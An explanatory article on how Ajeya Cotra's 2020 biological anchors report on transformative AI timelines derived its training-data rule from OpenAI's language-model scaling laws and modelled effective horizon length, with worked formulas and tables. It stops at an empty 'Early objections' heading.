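# How the 2020 biological anchors report used language model scaling laws to estimate training compute

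## The forecast and the scaling results available in 2020

The biological anchors report forecasts when computing power will be cheap enough, and budgets large enough, to train an artificial intelligence (AI) system with as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Ajeya Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a philanthropic funder whose causes include risks from advanced AI. The "anchors" are facts about biology, chiefly the computing power of the human brain, from which she estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system. Most of those estimates also required a rule for how much training data a neural network of a given size needs. She based that rule partly on language model experiments that OpenAI had published in January 2020.

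### The draft and its question

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) is a four-part draft report on transformative AI (TAI), dated July 2020. Cotra called it a work in progress that did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She made it public to gather feedback, inform people in the effective altruism community, and let researchers elsewhere build on it. The project grew out of discussions with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, but she said the conclusions were her own. On September 18, 2020, she posted the draft on the discussion forum LessWrong as *Draft report on AI timelines*. She warned there that the numerical estimates were "very much in flux" and that she had not yet worked in all the feedback received since July.

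According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, Cotra's report estimated the year in which a developer might be able to obtain the computation needed to train a "transformative model". This is a single model that, with many copies running, would change the world's course at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra also used a numerical test, which a model would meet by raising economic growth from roughly 3% a year to roughly 30%.

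Cotra separately estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when somebody could pay for it, given cheaper hardware, better algorithms and larger budgets. Past trends give some evidence for the second estimate. There was no trend to extend for the first, because nobody had trained anything like a transformative model, so she based that estimate on biology.

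Cotra's six anchors use biological evidence in different ways. The lifetime anchor is the computation that a human brain performs between birth and about age 32, and the evolution anchor is the computation that all animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. The three neural network anchors derive the size of an artificial network from the brain's computation per second. They differ in "effective horizon length" (short, medium or long), which is how much experience is needed to determine whether a small change to the model helped. The genome anchor uses the same computation per second, but its network has only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. The lifetime and evolution anchors give the total training computation directly, but the other four describe only a model, so Cotra also needed a rule for how much data to train it on.

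The table lists her median estimates in FLOP (floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication) and the weights that Epoch AI reports. The number after "e" is the power of ten, so 1e31 is a 1 followed by 31 zeros.

| Anchor | Needs a data rule? | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | No | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Yes | 1e31 | 15% |
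| Neural network, medium horizon | Yes | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Yes | 1e38 | 20% |
| Genome | Yes | 3e33 | 10% |
| Evolution | No | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that training would take more computation than any of the anchors implies. Estimates that use the data rule receive three quarters of the total weight.

### Why the brain does not settle the cost of training

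A neural network is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a computer feeds the network examples and, after each batch, shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the output. A language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, a typical language model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction, and calculating the adjustments takes about twice as many operations. Training therefore takes about 6 floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens uses about 1.2e20 FLOP.

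Cotra estimated the first of these numbers by comparison with the brain. Her central figure for the brain was about 1e15 FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten because human designs would probably be less efficient, which gave a model that performs about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of processing that corresponds to one second of human experience or work.

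To get from there to a parameter count, Cotra looked at existing networks, which perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they run. She expected a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times per second, based on the firing rates of synapses, how fast people read and speak, and human reaction times. Together, these ranges imply between 1e13 and 1e17 parameters. She centred her estimate on 3e14, slightly below her figure for the number of synapses in a human brain.

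This reasoning does not determine the amount of training. The networks of 2020 learned far less efficiently than people do, which counts against using the obvious biological candidate, the experience of one human lifetime. OpenAI trained its language model GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, which Cotra converted into about 3,000 years of human reading, yet she judged it much less useful than a person in virtually every language-based job. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft, played for 400,000 subjective years, while a human professional needs a few. *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky's summary of the report for lay readers, therefore treats the cost of training as a function of both the size of the model and the type of task, of which a brain comparison supplies only the size.

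A forecaster needs a formula, based on artificial networks, for how much training data a model with a given number of parameters requires. The formula also has to hold far outside the range that anyone has tested. OpenAI's January 2020 paper was an obvious place to look. Amodei co-wrote it, and Cotra and Christiano had commented on drafts.

### The OpenAI experiments

For *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and measured how well each one predicted text. Nearly all were transformers, the network design GPT-3 also uses. The smallest had 768 parameters and the largest 1.5 billion. These counts exclude the parameters that encode the vocabulary and each token's position, because the trends were cleaner without them. The researchers used between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of training text from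 WebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and given at least a minimal score. Most training runs had 250,000 steps, each using about half a million tokens.

The researchers also found that when they held the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of a network's width to its depth by a factor of 40 barely affected the results. A forecaster can therefore describe a future model by its parameter count without guessing at the rest of its design.

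Kaplan and colleagues measured performance by the loss. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 1.7 means the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 18%. Training loss is this score on the text the model learns from. Kaplan and colleagues mostly report test loss, which is the same score on text held back from training.

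The relations they found are power laws, meaning that one quantity is proportional to another raised to a fixed exponent. If y is proportional to x^0.5, for example, a hundredfold increase in x brings a tenfold increase in y, whatever the starting value of x.

**Loss against size, data and compute.** The loss fell as a power law in the number of parameters (exponent 0.076), in the number of training tokens (0.095) and in the amount of compute (0.050), provided that nothing else was holding the model back. In the case of size, the fitted formula is

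loss = (8.8e13 / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters. It gives a loss of about 4.0 for a model with 1 million parameters, 3.4 for 10 million, 2.8 for 100 million and 2.4 for 1 billion. Every tenfold increase removes about 16% of whatever loss remains, so the absolute gains shrink. A doubling of parameters removes 5%, a doubling of data about 6% and a doubling of compute about 3%. Kaplan and colleagues saw no levelling off within their range, although they noted that the curves must flatten at some point because nobody can predict text perfectly. They left open whether a lower loss would bring better performance on useful tasks.

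**Data needed to avoid overfitting.** A network that is large relative to its training set overfits: it picks up peculiarities of that particular text and stops improving on new text. To find out how much data prevents this, the researchers varied model size and dataset size together and fitted one equation to all the results. The penalty turned out to depend on the ratio of N^0.74 to the number of tokens, D. A model eight times larger therefore needs only about five times as much data. To keep the penalty within the variation they saw between runs with different random seeds, they estimated that

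D ≳ 5,000 × N^0.74

For 1 billion parameters this comes to about 23 billion tokens, which is roughly the whole of WebText2.

The exponent in this rule is not precise to two decimal places. It is the ratio of two exponents from the joint equation, 0.076 for model size and 0.103 for data. The separate fits gave a data exponent of 0.095, which would raise the ratio to 0.80. The joint equation also fitted poorly for the smallest datasets, and the researchers had not tuned the standard techniques for reducing overfitting when they changed the model's size. They also acknowledged that work from 2017 had found that data needs grow faster than model size, whereas they found that data needs grow more slowly.

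**The compute-optimal split.** A developer with a fixed budget faces another question, namely how to divide the compute between a bigger model and more data. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is the compute budget, and the best amount of data as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model about five times larger on about twice as many tokens. (In 2022 researchers at DeepMind corrected this split strongly in favour of data.)

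*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the advice looks odd beside the first set of exponents, since the loss falls faster with data than with parameters. The advice follows from the formula that Kaplan and colleagues fitted to their learning curves, in which the loss is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks very slowly as the model grows, with an exponent of about 0.077, while the second shrinks quickly with the number of training steps, with an exponent of 0.76. A modest amount of training therefore removes most of the second term, and further compute lowers the loss more when used on a larger model. For a given compute budget, the loss is lowest when the second term is about a tenth of the first, so the developer should stop well before the model has learned all it can. The researchers calculated that, compared with training to within 2% of that limit, this approach reaches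 the same loss with 2.7 times as many parameters and 65% less compute.

### Two data exponents and a breaking point

The paper thus gives two different rates at which data grows with model size. Data grows as N^0.74 under the overfitting rule, but only as about N^0.37 (the ratio of 0.27 to 0.73) along the compute-optimal path. Kaplan and colleagues said explicitly that the overfitting rule does not in general describe compute-efficient training. The choice matters little within the range of their experiments, but Cotra's central estimate of 3e14 parameters is about 200,000 times the size of their largest model. That increase in size multiplies the data requirement by about 8,000 under the overfitting rule and by about 90 along the compute-optimal path. Cotra settled on an exponent of about 0.8, close to the overfitting rule.

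Kaplan and colleagues also noticed that their trends could not all continue. Compute-efficient training adds data so slowly that, at a large enough scale, the predicted loss drops below what that amount of data should allow. They estimated that this would happen at around 1e12 parameters, 1e12 tokens and 1e4 petaflop/s-days of compute (about 9e23 FLOP), with an uncertainty of a factor of ten in either direction, and they expected the laws to fail at or before that point. The model in Cotra's central estimate has about 300 times as many parameters, and her short-horizon median for training it is about ten million times as much compute. Kaplan and colleagues also wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, which made it hard to know when to trust them.

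## How the report chose its rule for training data

Cotra assumed that the amount of data needed to train a network grows as a power of the network's size:

data points = K × P^α

Here P is the number of parameters, which Kaplan and colleagues call N. The scaling exponent α determines how fast the data requirement grows with P, and the scaling coefficient K sets its overall level. Cotra put α at about 0.8 and, in one worked example, K at 1,700. With an exponent of 0.8, a network with ten times as many parameters requires about 6.3 times as many data points.

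Cotra calculated training compute by multiplying the number of data points by the length of each data point in subjective seconds (H) and by the FLOP the model performs per subjective second (F). Because models with more parameters need more data, she expected developers to prefer designs that perform more operations with each parameter.

A data point in this rule is one round of feedback. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Cotra gave the example of a language model predicting one word and getting feedback on its prediction. For a program that plays StarCraft, a data point could be a ten-minute game and its result. The rule counts each of these as one data point, and the difference in length affects the calculation only through H.

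### The prior from learning theory

Many theoretical results in machine learning imply that the data needed to reach a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of parameters (α = 1). Cotra treated this as a weak prior and adjusted it based on experiments.

A standard textbook argument shows where the proportionality comes from. Suppose a computer stores each of a network's P parameters in 16 bits. The network then has 2^(16P) possible settings, and training selects one that makes few errors on the training examples. The danger is that the chosen setting did well by luck. For any single setting, the probability that its error rate on n random examples differs from its true error rate by more than ε is at most 2 × exp(−2nε²). Multiplying this by the number of settings gives an upper limit on the probability that any of them is misleading. To make that limit small, n has to exceed roughly

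(16 × ln 2 × P) / (2ε²)

which is proportional to P. If the tolerated difference ε is 10 percentage points, the formula requires about 550 examples per parameter.

OpenAI trained the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on only 1.7 tokens per parameter, so the guarantee calls for far more data than was used in practice. It covers the worst case, in which training could end at any setting of the parameters. It also does not account for Kaplan and colleagues' observation that larger language models reach a given loss after seeing fewer tokens. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect data requirements to grow roughly in proportion to parameters, but it is a poor guide to the coefficient, and experiments could reasonably move the exponent away from 1.

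### The measured exponents

Cotra considered two sets of experiments, one implying an exponent above the prior and the other an exponent below it. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, a 2017 paper by Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, implies an exponent of 1.39 across a range of supervised learning problems (those in which each training example comes with the right answer), including language modelling. The OpenAI paper by Kaplan and colleagues implies 0.74 or 0.37, depending on which of its relations one uses.

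The Baidu researchers measured how many data points it takes before a model of a given size can no longer overfit them, and they did not use regularization (techniques that reduce overfitting). Kaplan and colleagues used regularization and measured how much data a model needs to perform well. Cotra judged the second setting more relevant and gave it more weight. She settled on a median of 0.8 for α, with substantial uncertainty.

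Her preference seems reasonable, since a developer cares about performance and would use regularization. But Kaplan and colleagues had not retuned their regularization for each model size, and better tuning might have changed the exponent in either direction.

The exponent of 0.8 is higher than both OpenAI exponents and lower than the other two. Epoch AI says Cotra based her data requirements on a mix of machine learning theory and empirical considerations, which suggests that she used her judgement to pick a value between these numbers rather than calculating it from any one of them. The separate fits by Kaplan and colleagues also happen to give 0.80, but Cotra did not cite them as her source in Part 3, where she applied the rule.

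Cotra then used the same exponent for problems very unlike predicting text. In the long-horizon case, a data point might be an attempt to learn a new skill over several subjective months, and she assumed that the number of attempts would also grow with an exponent of about 0.8. She saw no compelling reason to expect transformative problems to scale more favourably than existing ones. This is a reason not to assume a lower exponent, but the true exponent could still be higher. She also found that estimating the rule from recent reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, could change the results by about a factor of ten.

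### Two relations in the OpenAI paper

The exponent of 0.74 comes directly from the overfitting relation, but the exponent of 0.37 requires a short conversion because Kaplan and colleagues expressed the compute-optimal split in terms of the compute budget C.

Suppose the best model size grows as C^a. Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where D is the number of tokens, so D is proportional to C/N. The best amount of data therefore grows as C^(1−a). To express data in terms of model size, turn the first relation around: C grows as N^(1/a). Substituting this into the second gives

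D ∝ N^((1−a)/a)

For a = 0.73, the exponent is 0.27/0.73, or 0.37. An even split, with a = 0.5, gives an exponent of exactly 1.

The conversion also works in reverse, since a = 1/(1+α). The table uses this formula to show the split of compute each exponent would imply if it described compute-optimal training. The last column shows how much the data requirement would grow if model size increased about 1,700 times, from GPT-3's 175 billion parameters to Cotra's central estimate of 3e14.

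| Basis for the exponent | α | Equivalent a | Growth in data from GPT-3's size to 3e14 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, compute-optimal split | 0.37 | 0.73 | 16 times |
| OpenAI, overfitting relation | 0.74 | 0.57 | 250 times |
| Cotra's median | 0.80 | 0.56 | 390 times |
| Learning theory | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1,700 times |
| Baidu experiments | 1.39 | 0.42 | 31,000 times |

Cotra considered both OpenAI exponents, but her median is close only to the one from the overfitting relation. In effect, she assumed that developers would divide compute far more evenly between model size and data than Kaplan and colleagues recommended.

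The overfitting relation applies when training continues until the model stops improving on new text, while the compute-optimal relation applies when training stops much earlier. Under both relations, larger models end with a lower loss, so neither describes how much data models of different sizes need to reach the same loss.

For Cotra's central model, the choice between them matters enormously. Her rule gives

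1,700 × (3e14)^0.8 ≈ 6.5e14 data points

and the overfitting relation gives

5,000 × (3e14)^0.74 ≈ 2.6e14 tokens

These differ by a factor of 2.5. Cotra's rule has a smaller coefficient but a larger exponent, so it requires less data than the overfitting relation for models below about 64 million parameters and more for larger models.

The compute-optimal relation takes two steps. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that a budget of one petaflop/s-day (8.64e19 FLOP) is best spent on a model with 1.3e9 parameters and about 2e10 tokens. The budget for which 3e14 parameters would be the best size is therefore

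(3e14 / 1.3e9)^(1/0.73) ≈ 2.2e7 petaflop/s-days

and the corresponding amount of data is

2e10 × (2.2e7)^0.27 ≈ 2e12 tokens

Cotra's rule requires more than 300 times this amount. The constants are rounded, and dividing the budget by 6N instead gives about 1e12 tokens, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

If the brief training implied by the lower figure were enough to make a brain-sized network transformative, Cotra's estimate would be far too high. The OpenAI results could not rule this out, because nobody knew what loss a transformative model would have to reach.

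There is good reason not to rely on the compute-optimal trend, though, because the budget in this calculation is about 2,000 times the one at which Kaplan and colleagues expected that trend to contradict their own law for data. The overfitting relation also has to be extrapolated very far to reach 3e14 parameters, but it does not lead to this contradiction. On the evidence available in 2020, its exponent of about 0.74 was the safer of the two.

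### The coefficient and the check against GPT-3

Cotra estimated the coefficient K from existing language model runs, so it reflects several features of those runs that she did not model separately, including the number of times a model trains on each data point. She expected this number to be close to one and included her uncertainty about it in K.

Noise in the feedback also affects K. In the interview with Filan, Cotra described an image classifier that gets feedback on only half of its answers, or on 1% of them. The classifier would need more images to learn the same thing, but it could process them in parallel. She was willing to assume that the tasks behind her extrapolation already contained a representative amount of this noise. If transformative tasks have much noisier feedback than those tasks, K should be larger.

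The value of 1,700 comes from an example in Part 3 in which Cotra estimated the cost of training a model to learn unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She did not explain there how she had arrived at it. Each data point in the example lasts one subjective hour, and the model performs 1e11 FLOP per subjective second:

3,600 × 1e11 × (1,700 × P^0.8) ≈ 2e25 FLOP

The printed formula uses 1e11 parameters, which would give about 4e26 FLOP. Her answer follows from 3e9 parameters, the size she had assumed just before, so the printed number appears to be a mistake.

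GPT-3 offers a simple check on the coefficient. For 175 billion parameters, Cotra's rule gives

1,700 × (1.75e11)^0.8 ≈ 1.7e12 data points

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 3e11 tokens. If each token counts as one data point, the rule requires 5.6 times that much data for a model of this size. The overfitting relation gives about 1.0e12 tokens and the compute-optimal relation about 1.2e11, so the amount OpenAI used lies between the two.

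OpenAI may have trained GPT-3 on less data than a model of its size could use, so the mismatch does not refute the rule. But it does show that the coefficient was poorly constrained. Keeping the exponent at 0.8 and choosing the coefficient K to match GPT-3 gives a K of about 300, which lowers the requirement at 3e14 parameters from 6.5e14 data points to about 1.2e14.

Cotra's published medians also suggest that 1,700 was not the centre of her distribution for K. Dividing her median compute for each neural network anchor by 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, and then by that anchor's median horizon length, gives about 3e13 data points for the short horizon, 1e14 for the medium and 3e14 for the long. All three are below the worked example's 6.5e14, so the example probably overstates the data requirement behind her forecast. This check is rough because she combined whole probability distributions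 and rounded the results.

Cotra set the rule aside in another part of the argument, where she estimated the cost of the same video-game learner assuming it needed only 7.5e8 parameters (the number of bytes in the mouse genome) and one data point per parameter. Her estimate was $2.25 million, compared with $200 million for the ordinary network. Nobody had built such a learner despite its low estimated cost and various attempts, which she counted as substantial evidence against the genome anchor.

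Cotra's own rule gives about 2.1e10 data points for a genome-sized network, or 28 per parameter. At her price of 1e17 FLOP per dollar, training it would cost about $77 million. That makes the genome-sized model only about three times cheaper than the ordinary one, instead of 90 times, so its absence in 2020 is much weaker evidence.

### The spread around the central values

Cotra gave both α and K probability distributions in Part 2 and carried them into the later calculations, but she did not restate their widths in numbers in Part 3. A pseudonymous writer on language models, nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the prior for data scaling as "pretty broad", with substantial weight on data growing in proportion to parameters or faster. Because the median exponent was 0.8, exponents of 1 or more must have had less than half the weight,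 but they evidently had enough that a later finding of proportional growth would have fallen within her forecast.

Cotra set the widths for α and K partly to fit a total uncertainty she had chosen in advance. Replying to comments on the draft, she explained that she had aimed for roughly five orders of magnitude of uncertainty in either direction in training compute, on top of the anchor itself. She divided this between model size and scaling behaviour according to which seemed more uncertain, and acknowledged that the division was somewhat arbitrary. The widths are therefore not statistical error bars on the measured exponents.

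She also chose not to widen the ranges further because the hypotheses would then overlap so much that it would be unclear what it meant to assign a probability to one of them. Very small models would bring a neural network anchor close to the compute range of the lifetime anchor, and very large ones would push it towards the evolution anchor or beyond.

Cotra noted that uncertainty about α matters less for the genome anchor, whose 7.5e8 parameters are within the range of models that already existed. Suppose K is adjusted to keep the data requirement fixed for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the largest that Kaplan and colleagues trained. Raising α from 0.8 to 0.9 then lowers the requirement by about 7% for a model with 7.5e8 parameters, but multiplies it by 3.4 for one with 3e14. Raising α from 0.8 to 1 multiplies the larger model's requirement by about 11.

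## The assumption about horizon length

Once the data rule has set the number of data points, training compute depends on how long each one lasts, which is the effective horizon length (H). Cotra considered values from one subjective second to about 32 subjective years, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty. Training at the highest value takes a billion times as much compute as at the lowest.

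### The cost of one data point

Cotra defined the effective horizon length of a machine learning problem as the average amount of data a model must process to tell, with a given level of confidence, whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. She expressed that amount in subjective seconds. The training compute is then

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

where F is again the FLOP per subjective second and the part in brackets is the data rule.

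Kaplan and colleagues measured data requirements for predicting text, where a model gets feedback on every token. At the human reading speed Cotra assumed, each token takes about a third of a subjective second. Someone who runs a company may wait months to find out whether a decision, such as entering a new market, was good. If a model had to learn this job purely from results, it would have to process months of experience for each piece of feedback. Assuming that each data point took only as long as reading a word would then greatly underestimate the training compute.

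In Cotra's central case, a data point that lasts one second requires 1e16 FLOP, while one that lasts a year requires about 3e23 FLOP, roughly as much as OpenAI used for all of GPT-3's training.

The AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon*, a blog post by the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, gives founding a company, leading a political campaign and fighting a war as tasks with horizons of years or decades. A model can practise predicting words billions of times, but it cannot practise these tasks at anything like that rate. (The "time horizon" that METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses to track progress is a different quantity: the amount of human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate.)

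For reinforcement learning, Cotra took the effective horizon to be the shorter of the task's length and the period over which the training method counts future rewards. Developers usually set this period with a discount factor γ slightly below 1. A reward t steps in the future counts for γ^t of its value, so the period is effectively about 1/(1−γ) steps, or 100 steps when γ = 0.99.

### Horizon and noise

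Noisy feedback affects K rather than H. In her interview with Filan (2021), Cotra explained why she separated the two, using making coffee as an example of a long horizon with little noise. The model has to walk to the kitchen, put on a pot, wait for it to boil and pour the coffee into a cup before it gets perfectly reliable feedback. Running many attempts in parallel does not shorten any of them. A developer can shorten the wait for feedback only by adding proxy rewards, such as a reward for each step in the right direction.

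Filan asked why this mattered for an estimate of total computation, since the total is the same whether a computer does the work in parallel or in sequence. Cotra replied that she had a view on whether existing tasks would make her estimate of horizons too high or too low, but no such view about noise. Discount rates in 2015 systems for Atari games implied a horizon of roughly 7 seconds. By 2020, the rates for the strategy games Dota and StarCraft implied 5 to 10 minutes. (Part 3 of her report gives only about 2 minutes for OpenAI's Dota system.) She expected horizons to keep growing as researchers moved to harder and more realistic tasks, so a forecast based on the horizons of existing tasks would be too low.

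This is a good reason to model H explicitly, but the definition in Part 1 does not separate H from noise. Cotra's list of things that can lengthen the horizon, quoted by the AI Futures Project, includes sparse feedback and slow consequences, but also noisy proxy signals, random outcomes, and rare inputs that matter a lot. A forecaster who follows this definition and also increases K for noisy feedback would count the same difficulty twice.

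### Three ranges

Cotra split the possible values of H into three ranges, one for each neural network anchor, a division she described as somewhat arbitrary. Within each range her distribution is log-uniform, so a value between 1 and 10 seconds, for example, is as likely as one between 10 and 100. The examples in the table come from her interview with Filan.

| Anchor | Range of H (subjective seconds) | In everyday units | Median | Example of a data point |
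|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 1 to 1,000 | Up to 17 minutes | 32 seconds | A ten-minute game of StarCraft |
| Medium horizon | 1,000 to 1 million | 17 minutes to 1.7 weeks | 8.8 hours | An hour on a maths problem before checking the answer |
| Long horizon | 1 million to 1 billion | 1.7 weeks to 32 years | 1 year | An animal's life up to the point where it does or does not reproduce |

The short range starts near the shortest horizons of problems researchers were already solving. The long range extends past the time a person in the ancestral environment would have needed to grow up and reproduce.

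Part 3 gives a different lower limit for the long range, about 8.8 hours, which is almost certainly a mistake. Cotra wrote that each range spans three orders of magnitude, but 8.8 hours to 32 years spans four and a half. She also gave the long range a median of about one year, which is correct if the range starts at 1 million seconds. If it started at 8.8 hours, the median would be about 65 days. She probably copied the wrong number, since 8.8 hours is the median of the medium range.

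### The argument from meta-learning

Cotra's case for long horizons starts with what a transformative model would have to do. To meet her numerical test, a model trained in 2020 would have to double the economy by about 2024. She thought it could do this by automating a large share of jobs, or by speeding up research enough to produce another transformative technology within a couple of years. In both cases, the model would constantly face problems that its training data did not fully cover, so it would have to learn new skills and concepts about as efficiently as a person does.

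The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), is far less efficient than that. It makes the same kind of small adjustment after every batch of examples, whereas a person can reason about what a new fact implies. Researchers had used SGD for decades without dramatically improving how much it learns from each example, and Cotra doubted that they would design a much better learning algorithm by hand. She expected them to rely instead on meta-learning, in which they use a simple method such as SGD to find a model that has its own, more sophisticated way of learning.

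The link to H comes from evolution. Cotra's best guess was that natural selection optimized the human ability to learn over many generations. She pointed out that many other animals also learn things their ancestors never encountered, such as dogs that learn over several months to guide blind people or herd sheep. The generations over which this ability evolved probably lasted several months or years on average. If it takes about a generation for natural selection to favor the better learner of two similar brains, a developer might need a similar amount of subjective time to compare two similar models.

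Cotra called this a naive default and thought the true value could be much lower. It is a much weaker claim than the evolution anchor, because only the length of each data point comes from evolution, while the number of data points still comes from the data rule.

The results available in 2020 were consistent with this argument but did little to support it. Cotra knew of no strong demonstration of a model learning something that would take a person more than a few minutes to learn, such as how to play a new video game. GPT-3 could pick up many language tasks from a few examples, but a person would already know how to do most of them from the description and could finish in under a minute. She thought models might have been too small and horizons too short for meta-learning to work well. But the same evidence also fits the view that SGD does not find good learning algorithms at any horizon.

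The step from generation length to horizon length is the weakest part of the argument. Natural selection acts on learning ability only through survival and reproduction, but a developer can test it directly by giving two models the same unfamiliar task and comparing their progress. Cotra reasoned similarly in her video-game example, basing the one-hour horizon on how long people take to learn a game. By that reasoning, H should depend on how long it takes to learn the skills that matter. Mastering a field of research, for example, takes people years, so the objection weakens the case for long horizons but doesn't eliminate it.

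Cotra also described what training with a long horizon might look like. Developers could place many copies of a model in rich simulated environments, where they would compete and cooperate over episodes lasting several subjective years. The need to outwit and persuade one another might favour general intelligence, as it may have done among humans. OpenAI had tried this on a very small scale with teams of AI agents playing hide-and-seek, which developed strategies nobody had taught them. Alternatively, a model might spend a few subjective years proving a theorem or writing a novel before a person judged the result.

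Either approach would have to run much faster than real time. For example, fitting three subjective years into three hours means running the model at almost 9,000 times human speed, so human interaction could supply only a tiny proportion of the training data.

### Ways to shorten the horizon

Cotra estimated that models trained with short horizons could automate, or make much more efficient, over 5% of the economically valuable work that people do. One of her examples was customer service. A developer could train a language model on text from the internet, then on transcripts of real calls, and finally improve it with ratings from customers or supervisors. She expected the horizon to be much shorter than a call, because much of the training would go into producing sensible English and the model could often find the right reply without looking ahead to the end of the call.

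Such work is easy to divide into short, repetitive pieces, but transformative work may not be. Cotra gave several reasons why developers might still be able to use shorter horizons for transformative work.

Developers can train a model on human judgement instead of waiting for slow results. The model can imitate experts, or people can reward actions that they expect to turn out well, as adults praise children for brushing their teeth. Rewards are especially useful when good actions are easier to recognise than to perform. A small amount of human feedback could train a small model to predict what people approve of, and that model could give feedback to the much larger one as often as necessary. But this feedback would be only as good as the human judgement behind it, and perhaps nobody knows which early steps in a research project will pay off.

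Long decisions can also consist of short steps. Someone deciding whether to sell a company can explain the decision as a series of simple judgements about the offer, the company's value and its prospects for growth. Developers might train a model to make each judgement, chain many judgements together, and then train the model to produce the final answer directly. Cotra compared this to how DeepMind trained AlphaZero, its system for chess and other board games, to imitate the results of its own slow search through possible moves.

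A model might also generalise from short problems to long ones. Cotra expected that a large enough model trained on arithmetic problems of increasing size would eventually learn the underlying rules and solve problems of any size. Humans also plan over periods longer than a generation, so she thought some generalisation of this kind was likely.

A model may also need very few long examples. Suppose it has to learn how to control a complicated body, with a horizon of one step, and which direction to walk in, with a horizon of 10,000 steps. If the first skill takes N data points and the second takes M, the average horizon is

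(N × 1 + M × 10,000) / (N + M)

Walking left is a simple rule, so M can be small. With a million short data points and 100 long ones, the average horizon is only 2 steps. Cotra thought something similar might have happened with OpenAI's Dota system, which beat human players with very strong fast-paced combat despite mediocre strategy over the whole game.

Finally, the task may be shorter than it looks. A venture capitalist's work includes separate investment decisions that each take hours or days, and a model could add a lot of value there without managing relationships that last for years. In other cases, the model acts only at the beginning, but the consequences take a long time. If simulating those consequences takes little compute compared with running the model, the long wait adds little to the total compute.

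Developers could combine these methods, but Cotra thought they would first need a lot of infrastructure and experience. She considered horizons of a few minutes more plausible in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. Her forecast kept the probability of each horizon length fixed over time, though she acknowledged that a more accurate model would make short horizons increasingly likely.

### Problems that mix horizons

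Most problems involve several horizons at once. A StarCraft player uses reflexes continuously, tactics several times a game and strategy over the whole game. A language model can learn grammar from passages a few words long, but it has to keep track of characters over a whole novel. The H in Cotra's formula is an average over all the training data, so a few very long data points can dominate it.

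She described three views of how the average might turn out. On one view, the model learns almost everything it needs by predicting what comes next. It builds up useful concepts from short data points and needs only a little extra training for tasks with longer horizons. H then stays close to its value for predicting text.

On another view, a model needs some fixed share of its data, perhaps 1% or 10%, to learn skills with long horizons, such as learning a complex new job. H is then at least that share multiplied by the long horizon. If 1% of the data points last a year, H is at least 3.7 days, which is in the medium range. If 10% do, H is at least 37 days, which is in the long range.

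Cotra suggested that the human genome might indicate how large the share of long data points has to be, since it contains so little information compared with the brain. On this reading of the genome anchor, a developer trains an ordinary large network but needs only as many long data points as the data rule gives for a network with 7.5e8 parameters. With an exponent of 0.8, that is about one data point in 30,000 for a network with 3e14 parameters. Horizons in the genome anchor range from 1 to 32 years and are typically about 5 years, so the long data points would add about an hour and a half to the average horizon. Cotra found this more plausible than the idea that researchers could build a transformative model with so few parameters, but she remained somewhat sceptical.

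The third view is that skills learned over short periods partly transfer to longer ones, so each longer timescale needs less data. A share q of the data has the shortest horizon, a share q of the remainder has the next shortest, and so on. Cotra's figures match a calculation with ten timescales (1 second, 10 seconds, and so on up to 1 billion seconds) in which the longest receives everything left over:

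H = q × 1 + q(1−q) × 10 + q(1−q)² × 100 + … + (1−q)⁹ × 1 billion

Cotra gave the results for q = 0.2 and q = 0.8, and the same formula gives the other two rows.

| q | Share of data points with the longest horizon | H | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 4.4 years | Long |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 25 days | Long |
| 0.8 | 1 in 2 million | 15 minutes | Short |
| 0.9 | 1 in 1 billion | 9 seconds | Short |

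Changing q from 0.2 to 0.8 therefore reduces the compute needed for training by a factor of about 150,000. Even when q is 0.8, the one data point in 2 million that lasts 32 years accounts for more than half of the average length. The model gives a short horizon only if skills transfer almost completely from each timescale to the next.

Cotra at first favoured the view that long-horizon training would dominate, but she became very uncertain after further discussion. She thought different intuitions on this point explained much of the disagreement about timelines among the people she talked to. She gave the medium-horizon anchor more weight than either of the others, which is a reasonable response to that uncertainty, but no measurement supported the choice.

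In the interview with Filan, she said that researchers had not directly studied the effective horizon length at all, and that studying it would be the most valuable way to make scaling research useful for timelines. She suggested training a model on a puzzle game such as *Baba Is You*, in which good players may take an hour to solve a level and the game gives no score along the way. If the model learned with much less computation than an hour-long horizon implied, she would put far more weight on short horizons. (Researchers tested the assumption on simpler tasks in 2023.)

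### Early objections

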